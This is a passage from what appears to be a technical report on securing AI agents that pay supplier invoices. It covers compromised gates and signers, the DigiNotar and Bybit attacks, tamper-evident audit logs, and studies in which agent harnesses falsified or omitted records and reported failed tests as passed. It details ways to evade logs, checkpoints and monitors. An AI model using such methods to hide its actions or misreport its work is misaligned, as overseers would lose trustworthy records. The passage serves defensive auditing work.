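| Read what passes through | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Feed false facts to the signer | No need, as there is no signer | Yes | Yes, but the signer does not rely on them |
| Leave an action out of the log | Yes | Only refusals, if the signer logs every signature | Only refusals, if the signer logs every signature |
| Rewrite old log entries | No | No | No |
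| Go on acting after removal | Yes, until the bank cancels the credential | Only with unexpired tokens | Only with unexpired tokens |

The first column also applies to a gate that keeps the signing key in its own enclave, but in that case the attacker can continue after removal only if they copied the key out.

### Forbidden, altered and repeated payments

When the gate holds the bank credential, the company's payment rules exist only in the gate. An attacker who controls the gate can ignore them and pay any account. The bank may have rules of its own, such as a daily limit, but it has no list of the company's approved suppliers.

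If the signer signs on request, an attacker who controls the gate can put their own account number in the request and get a valid token for it. Checking that the request came from the gate doesn't help, because the compromised gate did send it. The hash in the token protects only against changes made after signing.

An independent signer refuses to sign a payment to the attacker's account. But the attacker can ignore any rule that only the gate checks, such as which departments may order from which suppliers.

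The same applies to individual fields. If the signer checks the account and the amount but not the reference text, the attacker can replace the invoice number in that text. The supplier receives the right sum but can't tell which invoice it settles. The signer can prevent this by filling in the reference from its own records.

A compromised gate that holds the bank credential can repeat a payment by sending it again. If the signer signs on request, the gate can get a fresh token for the repeat payment. An independent signer rejects the request because the invoice is already on its list of approved invoices. The company has to protect that list from the gate and from staff mistakes. If staff restore the signer from last night's backup, the list loses today's approvals, and the gate can get those payments signed again.

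### Keeping the signer's facts independent

The independent signer's refusals are reliable only while the gate can't supply or edit the records the signer checks. The blog Unmitigated Risk describes a certificate service built on the same principle. One component reviews certificate applications, and another signs the certificates. When the reviewing component reports that a device has proved where its key is stored, the signing component checks the proof again itself before signing. The blog's author is building the service, and the post doesn't report any tests against an attacker.

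For invoices, the signer could also rely on facts supplied by the gate if another system had signed them, such as purchase orders signed by the purchasing system. The attacker couldn't alter an order without invalidating its signature, but they could submit an old version from before the company reduced or cancelled it. To confirm that the order was current, the signer would probably have to contact the purchasing system anyway.

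A compromised gate can also attack the signer through the requests it sends. An attacker who got into the gate through an overlong field could try the same thing on the signer, so the two programs should not share the code that reads payment requests. A small signer that accepts only one rigid format exposes much less code to attack.

### Refusing, delaying and reading

None of the three arrangements stops the gate from refusing a payment. The independent signer can only sign or reject payments that the gate submits, so it can't sign one the gate withholds. An attacker could withhold payments to one supplier until it stops delivering, or threaten to do so unless the company pays a ransom.

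If the gate refuses everything, the accounts department will notice within hours. Refusing one invoice in fifty is harder to spot, especially if the gate reports those invoices as paid. The company should check the bank's statement against the purchase orders that have fallen due, without using any figures from the gate. The company also needs another way to submit payments, such as a second gate on a different system.

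With an independent signer, the attacker can still choose which approved payments to make and when. They could submit every approved invoice on the first of the month, including those due on the thirtieth, and leave the account short when wages are due. The signer can prevent this by also checking due dates, but that adds a rule to maintain.

The attacker can also read whatever the gate handles, such as invoices, prices, supplier account numbers and approval tokens. A token is of little use to them because it covers one exact payment. The supplier records are more useful, since someone who knows the company's open orders and contacts can write convincing fake invoices. Removing the gate doesn't undo this disclosure, but the company can limit it beforehand by letting the gate look up only the supplier named in the current request, and by blocking the gate's connections to anything except the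 systems it needs.

### What the gate can hide

In the first arrangement, the gate can pay an invoice without sending anything to the company's own log. The payment still appears on the bank statement.

A separate signer can close this gap by writing a log entry before it releases each token. A compromised gate can then hide refusals and requests it never forwarded, but not approvals. This also holds for signing on request, although the entry may then describe a fraudulent payment as an ordinary one. If only the gate writes to the log, the second and third columns are no better than the first.

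The attacker can't rewrite old entries as long as the different party that keeps the log accepts only additions from the gate. If the gate's account on the log server can also delete files, keeping the log on another machine protects it very little.

### After the company removes the gate

Removing the gate ends the attack only if the attacker has no credentials that still work elsewhere. The company must therefore also have any copied bank password or signing key cancelled.

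With a separate signer, any unused tokens expire within two minutes. But the gate must log in to the signer, usually with its own key or password, and the attacker can copy that too. If staff rebuild the gate with the same login, the attacker can keep requesting signatures from another machine. The table's entry "only with unexpired tokens" therefore assumes that removal includes cancelling the gate's login to the signer.

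If an old login still works, an independent signer reduces the harm, because someone with that login can only propose payments. They can still use up the hourly allowance and delay legitimate payments.

### How much an attacker could take

Suppose the company's account contains $2 million and the gate holds the bank credential. If the bank sets no limit, the attacker can take the full $2 million in one payment. With a daily limit of $500,000, the attacker could copy the credential and use it to empty the account in four days, even if the company removed the gate after three hours.

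Now suppose a separate signer signs on request, with a limit of 20 signatures an hour and $5,000 per payment. The company again removes the gate after three hours. The most the attacker can take is:

20 signatures per hour × $5,000 × 3 hours = $300,000

This figure holds only if the signer enforces both limits itself, because a compromised gate can ignore its own limits. The signer must also count the signatures in the preceding 60 minutes. If it instead resets the count at the start of each hour, an attack from 9:30 to 12:30 touches four clock hours and can obtain 80 signatures, worth $400,000.

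A very quick response helps less than the formula suggests. The attacker can use a whole hour's allowance in the first minute, so the company could still lose $100,000 even if it removes the gate after five minutes. A patient attacker can also take $300,000 by making one false payment of $5,000 on each of 60 working days, without reaching the hourly limit or producing a rate the signer would detect as unusual.

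The company can also limit the daily total. If it rarely pays suppliers more than $40,000 a day, the signer could stop at that amount and require a person to approve any further payments. The three-hour loss would then fall from $300,000 to $40,000, if the attack took place within one day. The patient attacker would still get through, and on an unusually busy day some real suppliers would wait longer to be paid.

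With an independent signer, a payment succeeds only if it has a matching purchase order, so the attacker can't send money to their own account. They can still withhold approved payments. If each delay costs $20, delaying 30 payments costs the company $600, though the figure would be much higher if an important supplier stopped delivering.

These limits apply only to what the attacker can take through the gate. A company that uses the same bank credential on another server also has to count what an attacker could take through that server.

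### Testing with a hostile gate

Experiments with agent gates often assume the gate itself is sound. Rhodes and Kang let their attacker take over the planner, replay network traffic and fabricate records, but their proof excludes a compromised gateway key. Their tests cover attempts to bypass the gateway, but not a gateway that signs a false approval. They leave for future work designs that require several gateways to agree.

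A company can test this in a copy of its payment system that holds no real money. Staff would replace the gate with a program that has the same logins and network access but tries to steal. The program would ask the signer to approve a changed account number, present a used token, request a second token for a paid invoice and try to delete log entries. Staff would then shut it down and try its old login from another machine. The test would mostly find configuration mistakes, such as a database account that can write when it should only read. It would be less likely to find unknown flaws in the signer.

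In two real attacks on signing systems, described below, the attacker obtained valid signatures without needing to copy a key. Neither attack involved an AI agent.

### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority whose certificates browsers trusted worldwide. In June 2011 an intruder broke into its network. The security firm Fox-IT investigated, and *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs the intrusion.

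DigiNotar kept its private keys in hardware security modules in a physically well-protected room. On 1 July the intruder reached the servers that managed the certificates, and on 10 July created the first rogue certificate. Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 rogue certificates, for names such as google.com, skype.com and the CIA's website.

The intruder had taken control of all eight certificate servers, which played the same role as the gate in the invoice company example. The hardware modules protected the keys from theft, but they signed what the servers submitted, so the intruder could still misuse the keys.

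One certificate caused most of the known damage. An attacker used it to impersonate Google to people who were almost all in Iran, which probably exposed their email and passwords. A limit on the number of signatures would have reduced the total of 531 but would not have prevented this attack, which needed only one. The $300,000 limit for the invoice company works because each signature is worth at most $5,000, while a certificate for Google has no maximum value.

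The signatures also remained usable after the break-in ended. Hoogstraaten and colleagues dated the intruder's last traces to 24 July, but large-scale use of the Google certificate began on 4 August and continued until DigiNotar revoked it on 29 August. Without revocation, it would have stayed valid until July 2013. A payment token that expires after two minutes gives an attacker much less time to use it.

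#### How status requests exposed the certificates

DigiNotar first noticed the problem on 19 July, when staff repaired a routine test that had stopped working. The test compared issued certificates with the company's administrative records and found a mismatch. DigiNotar revoked the rogue certificates it knew about, and by the end of July it believed it had contained the incident.

DigiNotar had missed the Google certificate. The intruder had deleted records from the servers, and investigators later found the certificate's serial number only in a deleted database file. The certificate became public because of a check outside DigiNotar's control. Chrome applied an extra test to certificates for Google's own sites, and on 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted the resulting warning on a Google forum.

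The scale of the attack became clear from the OCSP requests that browsers sent to DigiNotar to check whether its certificates were still valid. Each request contained a certificate's serial number, so the victims' browsers sent DigiNotar the rogue certificate's number even though the intruder had removed that certificate from the records.

Hoogstraaten and colleagues examined about 27 million such requests. The Google certificate accounted for 654,313 of them, from 298,140 internet addresses, and 95% of those requests came from Iran. They also found requests for eight other serial numbers that matched no certificate they could recover. Four of those numbers did not appear even in the deleted files.

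DigiNotar's server had answered "good" to all of these requests. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011) explains that this was the normal answer under the standard when the server had no record of a serial number. The server answered "revoked" only if someone had revoked the certificate, and nobody could revoke a certificate that DigiNotar did not know about. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar changed the server to answer "revoked" for every serial number missing from the company's administrative records, which disabled the unknown certificates without anyone having to find them first.

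The method couldn't show which website an unknown certificate was for, because a request contained only a serial number. Prins notes that some of the unexplained requests may have come from security researchers, and that a careful attacker could evade this method. The certificate software may also have been able to issue a rogue certificate with the same serial number as a genuine one, which neither the request counts nor the new default would have exposed.

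An invoice company can similarly check every payment on its bank statement against its purchase orders. Like the serial numbers, the statement comes from outside the compromised system.

#### The key that needed a smartcard

Hoogstraaten and colleagues could rule out misuse for only one of DigiNotar's certificate authorities, the one that issued certificates for card payments in shops. The intruder had taken over that authority's server and installed a password-cracking tool on it. But the hardware module would not use a key until someone activated it with a smartcard, and that authority's card had reportedly been in a vault throughout the break-in.

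Other keys were permanently active because the servers automatically signed lists of revoked certificates at regular intervals. This meant the intruder could use a key at any hour.

This evidence is limited because DigiNotar had no records of when staff had activated its keys, and the claim about the vault came from DigiNotar itself. The logs of the card-payment server showed no activity during the break-in, but the intruder controlled that server and could have changed them. The invoice company could still have an employee activate the signer for one hour each morning. An attacker who controls the gate would then have one hour a day to request signatures, which comes to $100,000 a day instead of $2.4 million under the same limits as before.

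### Bybit

On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from one of the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit's wallets. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) calls it the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes it to North Korea.

Bybit's wallet had stronger protection than a signer that signs on request. Bybit used Safe{Wallet}, which required at least three of its signers to approve each transaction. According to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, they approved with hardware wallets, devices that keep a signing key away from the computer.

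The attackers altered what the signers saw. Each signer thought they were approving an ordinary transaction but authorised a different one. All the signatures were valid and came from the right people.

This corresponds to the invoice company's independent signer getting its facts through the gate. The signers could have refused the transaction if they had known what it was, but they judged it from a display that the attackers controlled. Requiring their approval therefore did little to limit what the attackers could do.

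Requiring three signers did not fix this because all three could be deceived in the same way. If each signer misses a bad transaction one time in ten and their mistakes are independent, all three miss it one time in a thousand. But all three could be almost certain to miss it if they read the same false screen. A company that asks two managers to approve a large payment should therefore have at least one of them look up the supplier's account number in a separate source.

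The signers could have checked the transaction's full details on the hardware device, but Communications of the ACM reports that they approved it without doing so. The theft was therefore partly a human error, but a predictable one, because people who approve many routine transactions get used to relying on the convenient screen. A separate display protects them only if it shows the recipient and the amount in a form they can read quickly, and if they read it.

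#### A break-in at the supplier

The false display did not require a break-in at Bybit. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation, which is connected with the wallet product, attributed the attack to a compromised computer belonging to a Safe{Wallet} developer. Bybit (2025) announced that two outside firms it had hired found no sign of a compromise in Bybit's systems. Bybit had an obvious interest in that result, but the foundation's statement supports it and is more convincing because it places the fault on the foundation's own side. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reports the same finding from the interim investigation by Sygnia, one of the two firms.

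An invoice company that buys its gate from a vendor has the same exposure, because an attacker could alter the gate through the vendor's update without touching the company's network. If the vendor also supplied the signer, one compromised developer might be able to change both. Buying or building the signer separately costs more but removes that shared weakness.

According to The Block, the attackers used a single approval to take control of the wallet, so they did not need to deceive the signers again for each transfer. If the invoice company's signer signs only supplier payments that match a purchase order, it will refuse a request to change who controls the account, even one that three employees have approved.

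## What an outside audit log can and cannot prove

After a theft, the invoice company, its bank and perhaps a court will try to work out from the log what happened. They need to know that nobody has changed the recorded entries (integrity) and that every action has an entry (completeness). Cryptography can provide strong evidence of integrity, but it cannot show on its own that the log is complete, because an action that was never recorded has no entry to check.

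In the invoice example, a separate party runs the log, so a compromised gate can't edit old entries. But that party, or an attacker who breaks into its server, could still edit them. Several methods let an auditor detect such edits without trusting whoever stores the log.

### Hash chains

A hash chain ties each entry to all the entries before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), i, e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. Suppose the log has these four entries, with made-up hashes shortened to four characters:

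| i | Entry | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed: $4,000 to the packaging supplier | a81f |
| 2 | Refused: $900 to an unknown account | 3c07 |
| 3 | Allowed: $9,500 to the attacker's account | e95b |
| 4 | Allowed: $1,200 to the courier | 40d2 |

The attacker wants to hide entry 3, so they replace their account number with a cleaning company's. An auditor who recomputes the third hash gets 11b6, which doesn't match the stored e95b. If the attacker also changes the stored hash to 11b6, the fourth hash no longer matches, because the log's software computed it from e95b.

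An attacker can delete entries 3 and 4 from a four-entry hash-chained log. The remaining two entries still form a valid chain, so an auditor can't distinguish the result from a log that only ever had two. An attacker who controls the whole log can also change entry 3 and recompute the hashes from that entry onward, since hashing needs no secret.

In *BioFirewall*, Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) acknowledge both weaknesses in the log of their system, which screens AI-generated plans for editing genomes. Their software can check the log against a hash and an entry count stored elsewhere, but users have to arrange that storage themselves.

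### Checkpoints

The latest hash and the entry count form a checkpoint, which a party that doesn't control the log should keep. After the fourth entry, the checkpoint is (4, 40d2). If the attacker deletes two entries, the count no longer matches the checkpoint. If they rewrite entry 3 and recompute the chain, the fourth hash no longer matches. That hash depends on all four entries, so one checkpoint is enough to detect a change to any of them. The party that keeps it stores only a few dozen bytes and never sees the company's prices or suppliers.

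An attacker who controls the log can still change entries made after the latest checkpoint. If the log sends a checkpoint hourly, on the hour, the attacker can steal money at 10:05 and rewrite the entry before 11:00. The 11:00 checkpoint will then match the false version.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) measured what each layer of protection adds. They edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 simulated agent actions. A hash chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed the changes to the last entry because no later hash covers that entry.

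Their full system groups actions into batches and publishes a checkpoint for each batch on a public blockchain, a shared record that no single party can easily rewrite. Larger batches cost less but leave entries exposed for longer:

| Actions per checkpoint | Longest exposure | Cost per 100,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $0.23 |

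The costs are projections for a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, and the exposure times assume one action per second. The invoice agent is much slower. If it records 20 actions an hour, a checkpoint after every 100 would leave some entries exposed for five hours. The company should instead send checkpoints at fixed intervals, such as once a minute.

Whoever receives the checkpoints should raise an alarm when one is late, because an attacker might be withholding it. Agents using the Flight Recorder also keep working when the blockchain is unavailable, so the records of their latest actions stay exposed until the connection returns.

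If the attacker destroys the log and nobody has a copy, the company can use the checkpoint to prove that a log with four entries existed, but it can't recover the entries or prove what they contained. It therefore needs a second copy of the entries as well as the checkpoint.

### Keys that change after every entry

A machine that can't send frequent checkpoints can protect its recent entries with a changing key. Schneier and Kelsey designed this method for a computer that an attacker might eventually capture (*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, 1999). The conference version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, sets out the steps.

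The logging machine and a trusted machine start with a shared secret key, A_1. For each entry, the logging machine computes an authentication code over the chain's current hash, then derives the next key:

code_i = MAC(A_i, h_i)

A_(i+1) = H(A_i)

It immediately erases A_i. Anyone with the current key can compute the next one, but there is no known practical way to compute the previous one. An attacker who takes over just before entry 5 finds only A_5, so they can't produce a new code for an altered entry 3. The trusted machine still has A_1, so it can derive every later key and check every code.

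The method also exposes deletions. When the logging machine closes a log, it writes a final entry with the key for that position. An attacker who cuts the log back to two entries would need A_3 to add a valid final entry, but the machine has already erased A_3. Without a valid final entry, the trusted machine can detect that something is missing, but not what it was.

If checkpoints are hourly and an attacker breaks in at 10:40, keys that change over time would protect the entries from 10:00 to 10:40, which a plain hash chain would leave exposed. They can't protect entries written after 10:40, because the attacker has the current key and can write anything. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces an email in which Kelsey gives the same warning, that these logs work only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes them.

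Because the trusted machine shares the key, it can also forge entries, and Yavuz, Ning and Reiter point out that the public can't verify logs of this kind. The invoice company could use such a log for its internal checks, but not to settle a dispute with its bank.

Schneier and Kelsey present their method as a compromise for machines with poor connections. If the gate can immediately send every new entry to another machine, the company doesn't need to keep changing keys to protect old entries.

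### Merkle trees

Checking a single entry in a plain hash chain is slow. If the packaging supplier wants proof that its payment is in a log of a million entries, it might have to recompute every hash from that entry to the latest checkpoint.

A Merkle tree shortens the proof by combining hashes in pairs. For four entries:

a = H(e_1), b = H(e_2), c = H(e_3), d = H(e_4)

root = H(H(a, b), H(c, d))

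The checkpoint holds the root instead of the chain's latest hash. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the log keeper supplies d and H(a, b). The auditor hashes the entry to get c, hashes c together with d, hashes H(a, b) together with that result, and checks that the final hash matches the root. The auditor doesn't need to see the other three entries.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a log with 2^20 entries (about 1.05 million), the proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a working prototype for a log of 80 million events. It estimates that a hash chain might need 800 MB of data to prove that one event was in the log, whereas the prototype used about 3 KB.

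Their tree can also produce an incremental proof, which shows that a new checkpoint extends an older one without changing any earlier entry. Suppose an auditor holds Monday's checkpoint and receives Tuesday's. The log keeper supplies a few hashes that the auditor uses to recompute both checkpoints. If someone altered a Monday entry overnight, no set of hashes will match both.

These proofs help only if somebody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach warn that a log keeper who knows nobody will check a new entry can change it without detection. They therefore require whoever submits an entry to send the resulting checkpoint to auditors immediately.

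### Witnesses

A dishonest log keeper can also show different histories to different people. It could give the company's auditor a log without the $9,500 theft and give the bank a log that includes it. Each version has valid hashes, so neither reader will notice anything wrong unless they compare checkpoints.

Independent witnesses make that comparison routine. Each witness stores the last checkpoint it signed and signs a new one only after receiving proof that it extends the old one. Suppose there are five witnesses and auditors accept only checkpoints with at least three signatures. Two conflicting checkpoints would need six signatures between them, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do.

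In the Flight Recorder tests, neither the hash chain nor the Merkle tree detected a split history when the verifier saw only one version. Comparing the ten alternative histories with the published checkpoints exposed all of them.

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) combines many of these methods. Its system records an agent's run in a signed file, adds a trusted timestamp and enters the file in a Merkle log with witnesses. It rejected all three kinds of tampering tested. However, anyone who holds the signing key can sign a false record that passes every later check. The system also drops events if its local storage fills up, to avoid delaying the agent. In ten test scenarios, it recorded every expected model call and MCP tool call, but it scored only about 65% on a broader measure of completeness because it doesn't yet capture some kinds of event.

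### Two histories with the same log

Better signatures and more witnesses don't solve the problem of missing events, as Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves with a simple argument. Suppose the company claims that every supplier payment its agent made in September had a valid approval. Consider two possible histories:

- In history A, the agent made two payments. Both had approvals, and the company's software recorded both.
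- In history B, the agent made the same two payments and a third without approval, perhaps through the bank's website. The company's software recorded only the two approved payments.

The two histories leave the same signed log, so any rule that judges the claim from this log alone must give the same verdict on both. "Supported" would be wrong for history B, and "contradicted" would be wrong for history A. Zhao calls a rule sound if it never returns either verdict wrongly, so a sound rule can only answer "undecidable" here.

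Checkpoints don't help, because the two logs have the same entries and therefore the same hashes. Entry numbers don't help either. If the software never records the third payment, it gives the number 3 to the next payment it records, and the auditor sees no gap.

The proof assumes that the audited party may leave actions out of the log but never invents any. A real attacker could do both, which could only make the log less reliable.

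The claim that the agent made no unapproved payments is easier to disprove than to support. One payment without an approval disproves it, if the payment definitely came from the agent and the signer's list of approvals is complete. To support it, the auditor needs evidence that would have revealed any unapproved payment. Zhao's usual source for this evidence is a second writer, a party outside the operator's control that records the same actions.

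Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their recorder. As another partial remedy, they suggest that future work could run the recorder in an attested enclave, so that outsiders could check that nobody had replaced its code. An attacker could still exploit a flaw in the approved code or reach the bank by a route that avoids the recorder.

Some claims are too vague for any log to settle. Zhao's definition of a checkable claim requires the company to specify four things before anyone looks at the evidence:

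- the policy and its version, such as version 41 of the payment rules;
- the actions and period, such as all the agent's supplier payments in September;
- the records and who writes each one, such as the signer's log and the bank's statement;
- the rule for reaching a verdict.

The claims "our payments are safe" and "our logs are tamper-proof" specify none of these. Even a fully specified claim about the logs would need outside evidence that they are complete.

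### What Hearsay tested

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies the harness, the software that runs an agent's model, calls tools on its behalf and writes the record of what happened. In its experiment, the harness's own hash chain exposed none of 28 planted faults, while a record kept outside the harness exposed all 28. Zhao cites the same figures.

For the 28-fault test, the researchers modified aider, a coding agent, to write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out one of the model's replies, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain verified every time because aider computed it over the false record. The test was easy for the outside record because the researchers knew in advance what was false.

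They also examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and found that the harness was the only writer in all of them, including the three that kept an append-only log, one with a checksum. The other thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check. A language model made these judgments and had to quote the relevant code for each one. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the frameworks and gave the remaining one partial credit.

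#### Records with missing events

Records can be incomplete even without an attacker. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor its own rejection. This or a similar omission occurred in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, and all the resulting records looked orderly.

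An invoice gate could have the same fault. If the agent submits three payments together, the gate rejects the batch without recording it, and the agent then retries with only one, the log will contain only the retry. An auditor looking for signs of an attack would never see the other two payments.

#### What a careful reader can find

Dai and colleagues tested whether careful readers could make up for having only one record. They used five harnesses and models from three companies to produce 364 runs of fourteen programming tasks. Language models then read the records and tried to identify the original programming fault and any later alteration.

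The records were useful for understanding the fault. On the first set of runs, three reading models identified it in 91%, 74% and 81% of cases. With only the final code, none managed more than 17%. But they were much worse at detecting tampering:

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Unaltered records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
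| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Gemini detected the most alterations but also flagged many unaltered records. The researchers had refined their alterations until another model couldn't detect them, so cruder tampering might be easier to detect.

Missing replies were especially hard to detect. Claude flagged 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply as unfaithful, but it also flagged 5 of 13 honest records. DeepSeek did worse, flagging 8 of the 14 incomplete records and 11 of 14 honest ones. An invoice company can't expect even a careful auditor to notice a missing payment by reading the gate's log alone.

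#### Comparing two records

The second record came from the sandbox in which the harness ran. It covered everything that passed between the harness and the model, as well as the programs started and files changed. The researchers checked each record against the other. An event found only in the sandbox's record is one the harness left out, and an event found only in the harness's record is one it invented or altered.

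In the strictest test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before collecting 84 new runs. The comparison found 64 of 66 planted alterations. It also flagged 15 of the 84 unaltered records, but these were not false alarms, because SWE-agent really had dropped calls from them. An earlier test on five record formats found 109 of 115 alterations, but its false-alarm rate is less certain. With the exceptions chosen in advance, the comparison flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records, and the researchers reduced this to one partly by adding exceptions after reading the records.

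They then gave a model the comparison rules and asked it to add false text that would pass, in two rounds of 50 attempts. Under the original rules, all 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence succeeded, because the rules checked whether a sentence had occurred but not how many times. A payment audit with the same flaw would accept two log entries for the same $4,000 when the bank statement shows only one payment. After the first round, the researchers changed the rules so that each genuine event could be matched only once, and the revised rules caught all 50 attempts in the second round.

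A harness can also falsify both its own record and the sandbox's copy of the model's messages by altering information before the model sees it. In 14 runs, the researchers had the harness try to report failed tests as passed, both to the model and in its own record. The sandbox's copy of the messages contained the same false results. The sandbox also kept a separate record of program results, which revealed the falsification in all 11 runs that had a failed test to hide.

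The sandbox was independent of the harness, but the people running the experiment could have rewritten its record. To check for this, the researchers retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and every copy matched. The invoice company's bank can provide a similar check because it keeps a record that the company's staff can't edit.

The runs lasted at most seven minutes and used coding tools as harnesses, not payment systems. The results support having a second writer, but they don't show how many false alarms a busy finance department would get.

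### Reconciling payments in both directions

For supplier payments, the company can compare the signer's log with the bank's statement, using the token's number to match them:

| Token number | Signer's log | Bank statement | What to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7301 | $4,000 to the packaging supplier | The same payment | Nothing |
| 7302 | $1,200 to the courier | No payment | Whether the gate withheld the token or the payment is still pending |
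| 7303 | $600 to the cleaning company | $6,000 to the cleaning company | Why the bank accepted a different amount |
| None | No entry | $9,500 to an unknown account | Which route the payment took |

Checking each entry in the signer's log against the bank statement would reveal the missing courier payment but not the $9,500 payment, while checking each payment on the statement against the log would reveal only the $9,500 payment.

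Both records must contain enough detail to be compared. Zhao found that a September 2026 draft standard for agent identity lists seven minimum fields for an audit record but leaves out details such as the recipient. A log with only those fields could show that the agent requested a payment but not where the money went.

A mismatch doesn't always prove wrongdoing. In Zhao's teaching example about an agent that sends emails, the signed log lists three emails but the mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its usual path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The invoice company can remove some of this uncertainty by giving the agent its own bank credential, so that staff payments don't look like the agent's.

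If the signer's log for one hour disappears during a storage upgrade, the auditor can't find approvals for that hour's payments. Zhao would call those payments undecidable and report the lost log as a separate failure. An auditor who treated them all as unapproved might accuse the agent of violations that never happened.

The second record also has to be independent in practice. If one administrator can edit both the signer's log and the company's copy of the bank statement, a thief with that person's password can make the two records agree. The auditor should get the statement directly from the bank. Even then, the statement covers only accounts at that bank, and a payment from an account the auditor doesn't know about will appear in neither record.

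### Receipts signed by the resource

A bank statement is usually not a signed record of the exact request the bank received. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that services issue such records themselves. In the proposed protocol, called Sello, the bank would do the following for each payment:

1. Check the credential that authorises the agent to call the bank. It also contains the company's public encryption key, protected by the issuer's signature.
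2. Make the payment or refuse it.
3. Write a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the request and response.
4. Encrypt the receipt so that only the company can read it.
5. Sign the encrypted receipt with the bank's own key.
6. Publish it in a Merkle log whose checkpoints independent witnesses sign.

The company finds its receipts by searching the log for a hash of the agent's credential. A compromised gate can't forge a receipt because it doesn't have the bank's key, and it can't replace the encryption key without invalidating the issuer's signature.

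The log also records when each receipt arrived. A thief who stole the bank's signing key could backdate a false receipt but couldn't change its arrival time in the log, so the company can reject receipts that arrived after the bank cancelled the key.

In tests on a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 ms and checking one about 0.28 ms, excluding the network trip to a public log. Figuera suggests that services respond to the agent first and publish the receipt afterwards. This avoids delaying the payment, but a crash in between could lose the receipt.

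Receipts leave several gaps:

- If the agent never contacts a participating service, there is no receipt. An empty log could mean that the agent did nothing or that it acted somewhere else.
- A dishonest service can sign a false receipt or, presumably, fail to issue one.
- A log keeper could return ten of the company's twenty receipts. All ten would pass every check, and the company wouldn't know about the others.

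To guard against a log keeper that hides receipts, the company can download the whole log and search it locally, or have the bank publish each receipt in several independent logs. The log keeper could also sign a statement that its search results are complete up to a certain entry, but Sello's current version doesn't include this.

The biggest obstacle is that services have little reason to issue receipts, and Figuera describes adoption in 2026 as zero. Until banks issue them, the company can get much of the benefit by putting the token number in the payment reference and checking the ordinary bank statement.

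### Requiring a log entry before signing

The company can also prevent some gaps by making the log part of the approval process. The signer would refuse to issue a token until it had proof that an outside log contained the payment:

1. The gate sends the payment details and its decision to the log.
2. The log adds an entry and returns a Merkle proof with a new checkpoint signed by the witnesses.
3. The gate sends the payment and the proof to the signer.
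4. The signer computes the entry's hash from the payment it is about to sign, then checks the proof and the witnesses' signatures.
5. If everything matches, the signer issues the token.

In step 4, the signer must not accept a hash from the gate, for the same reason that the bank computes its own hash when it checks a token.

Figuera traces a similar principle to CoSi, a 2016 protocol in which a group of witnesses validates and publicly logs a statement before anyone relies on it. Rhodes and Kang's effector also waits for a signed acknowledgement from a recorder before acting. NovaFabric and the Flight Recorder instead let the agent continue when part of the recording system is unavailable.

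If the bank accepts only tokens from this signer, every payment it accepts should have a log entry with the correct account and amount. An attacker who controls the gate can lie about the reason for a payment but can't hide its destination from the log. To protect against a compromised signer too, the bank could require the Merkle proof as well as the signature.

A log entry shows that the signer could approve the payment, but not that the bank made it. The token might expire unused, or the bank might reject it, so the company still has to compare the log with the bank statement. The log may also omit requests that the gate refuses or withholds, because they never need a token. If someone can pay through the bank's website without a token, the signer's rule doesn't apply to that payment.

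The log also becomes another service whose failure stops payments. If the gate, the signer and the log each fail independently 0.1% of the time, a task with 100 payments and no retries would finish about 74% of the time, compared with 82% without the log. The signer could accept proof from any one of three independent logs, but auditors would then have to read all three to see every payment.

### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

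Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Zhao, the EU's amended timetable applies this requirement from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to the products covered by Annex I. Coverage depends on the agent's use or the product it belongs to, so an agent that only pays suppliers may fall outside both groups.

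The article does not specify which records would prove or disprove a particular claim, or who should write them. Bindschaedler and colleagues add that it does not require cryptographic protection against tampering. A company could therefore have automatic logging and still be unable to prove that its agent made no unapproved payments.

In September 2026, a more detailed international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. Zhao had not been able to read either, but recommends that such guidance require a named second writer for every class of consequential action and regular comparison of the two writers' records.

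## Risks that remain when the gate works

A harmful payment can still get past an uncompromised gate, either because the gate's rules permit it or because the money takes a route the gate does not cover. Tests give some idea of how much working gates stop and let through.

### What working gates stop

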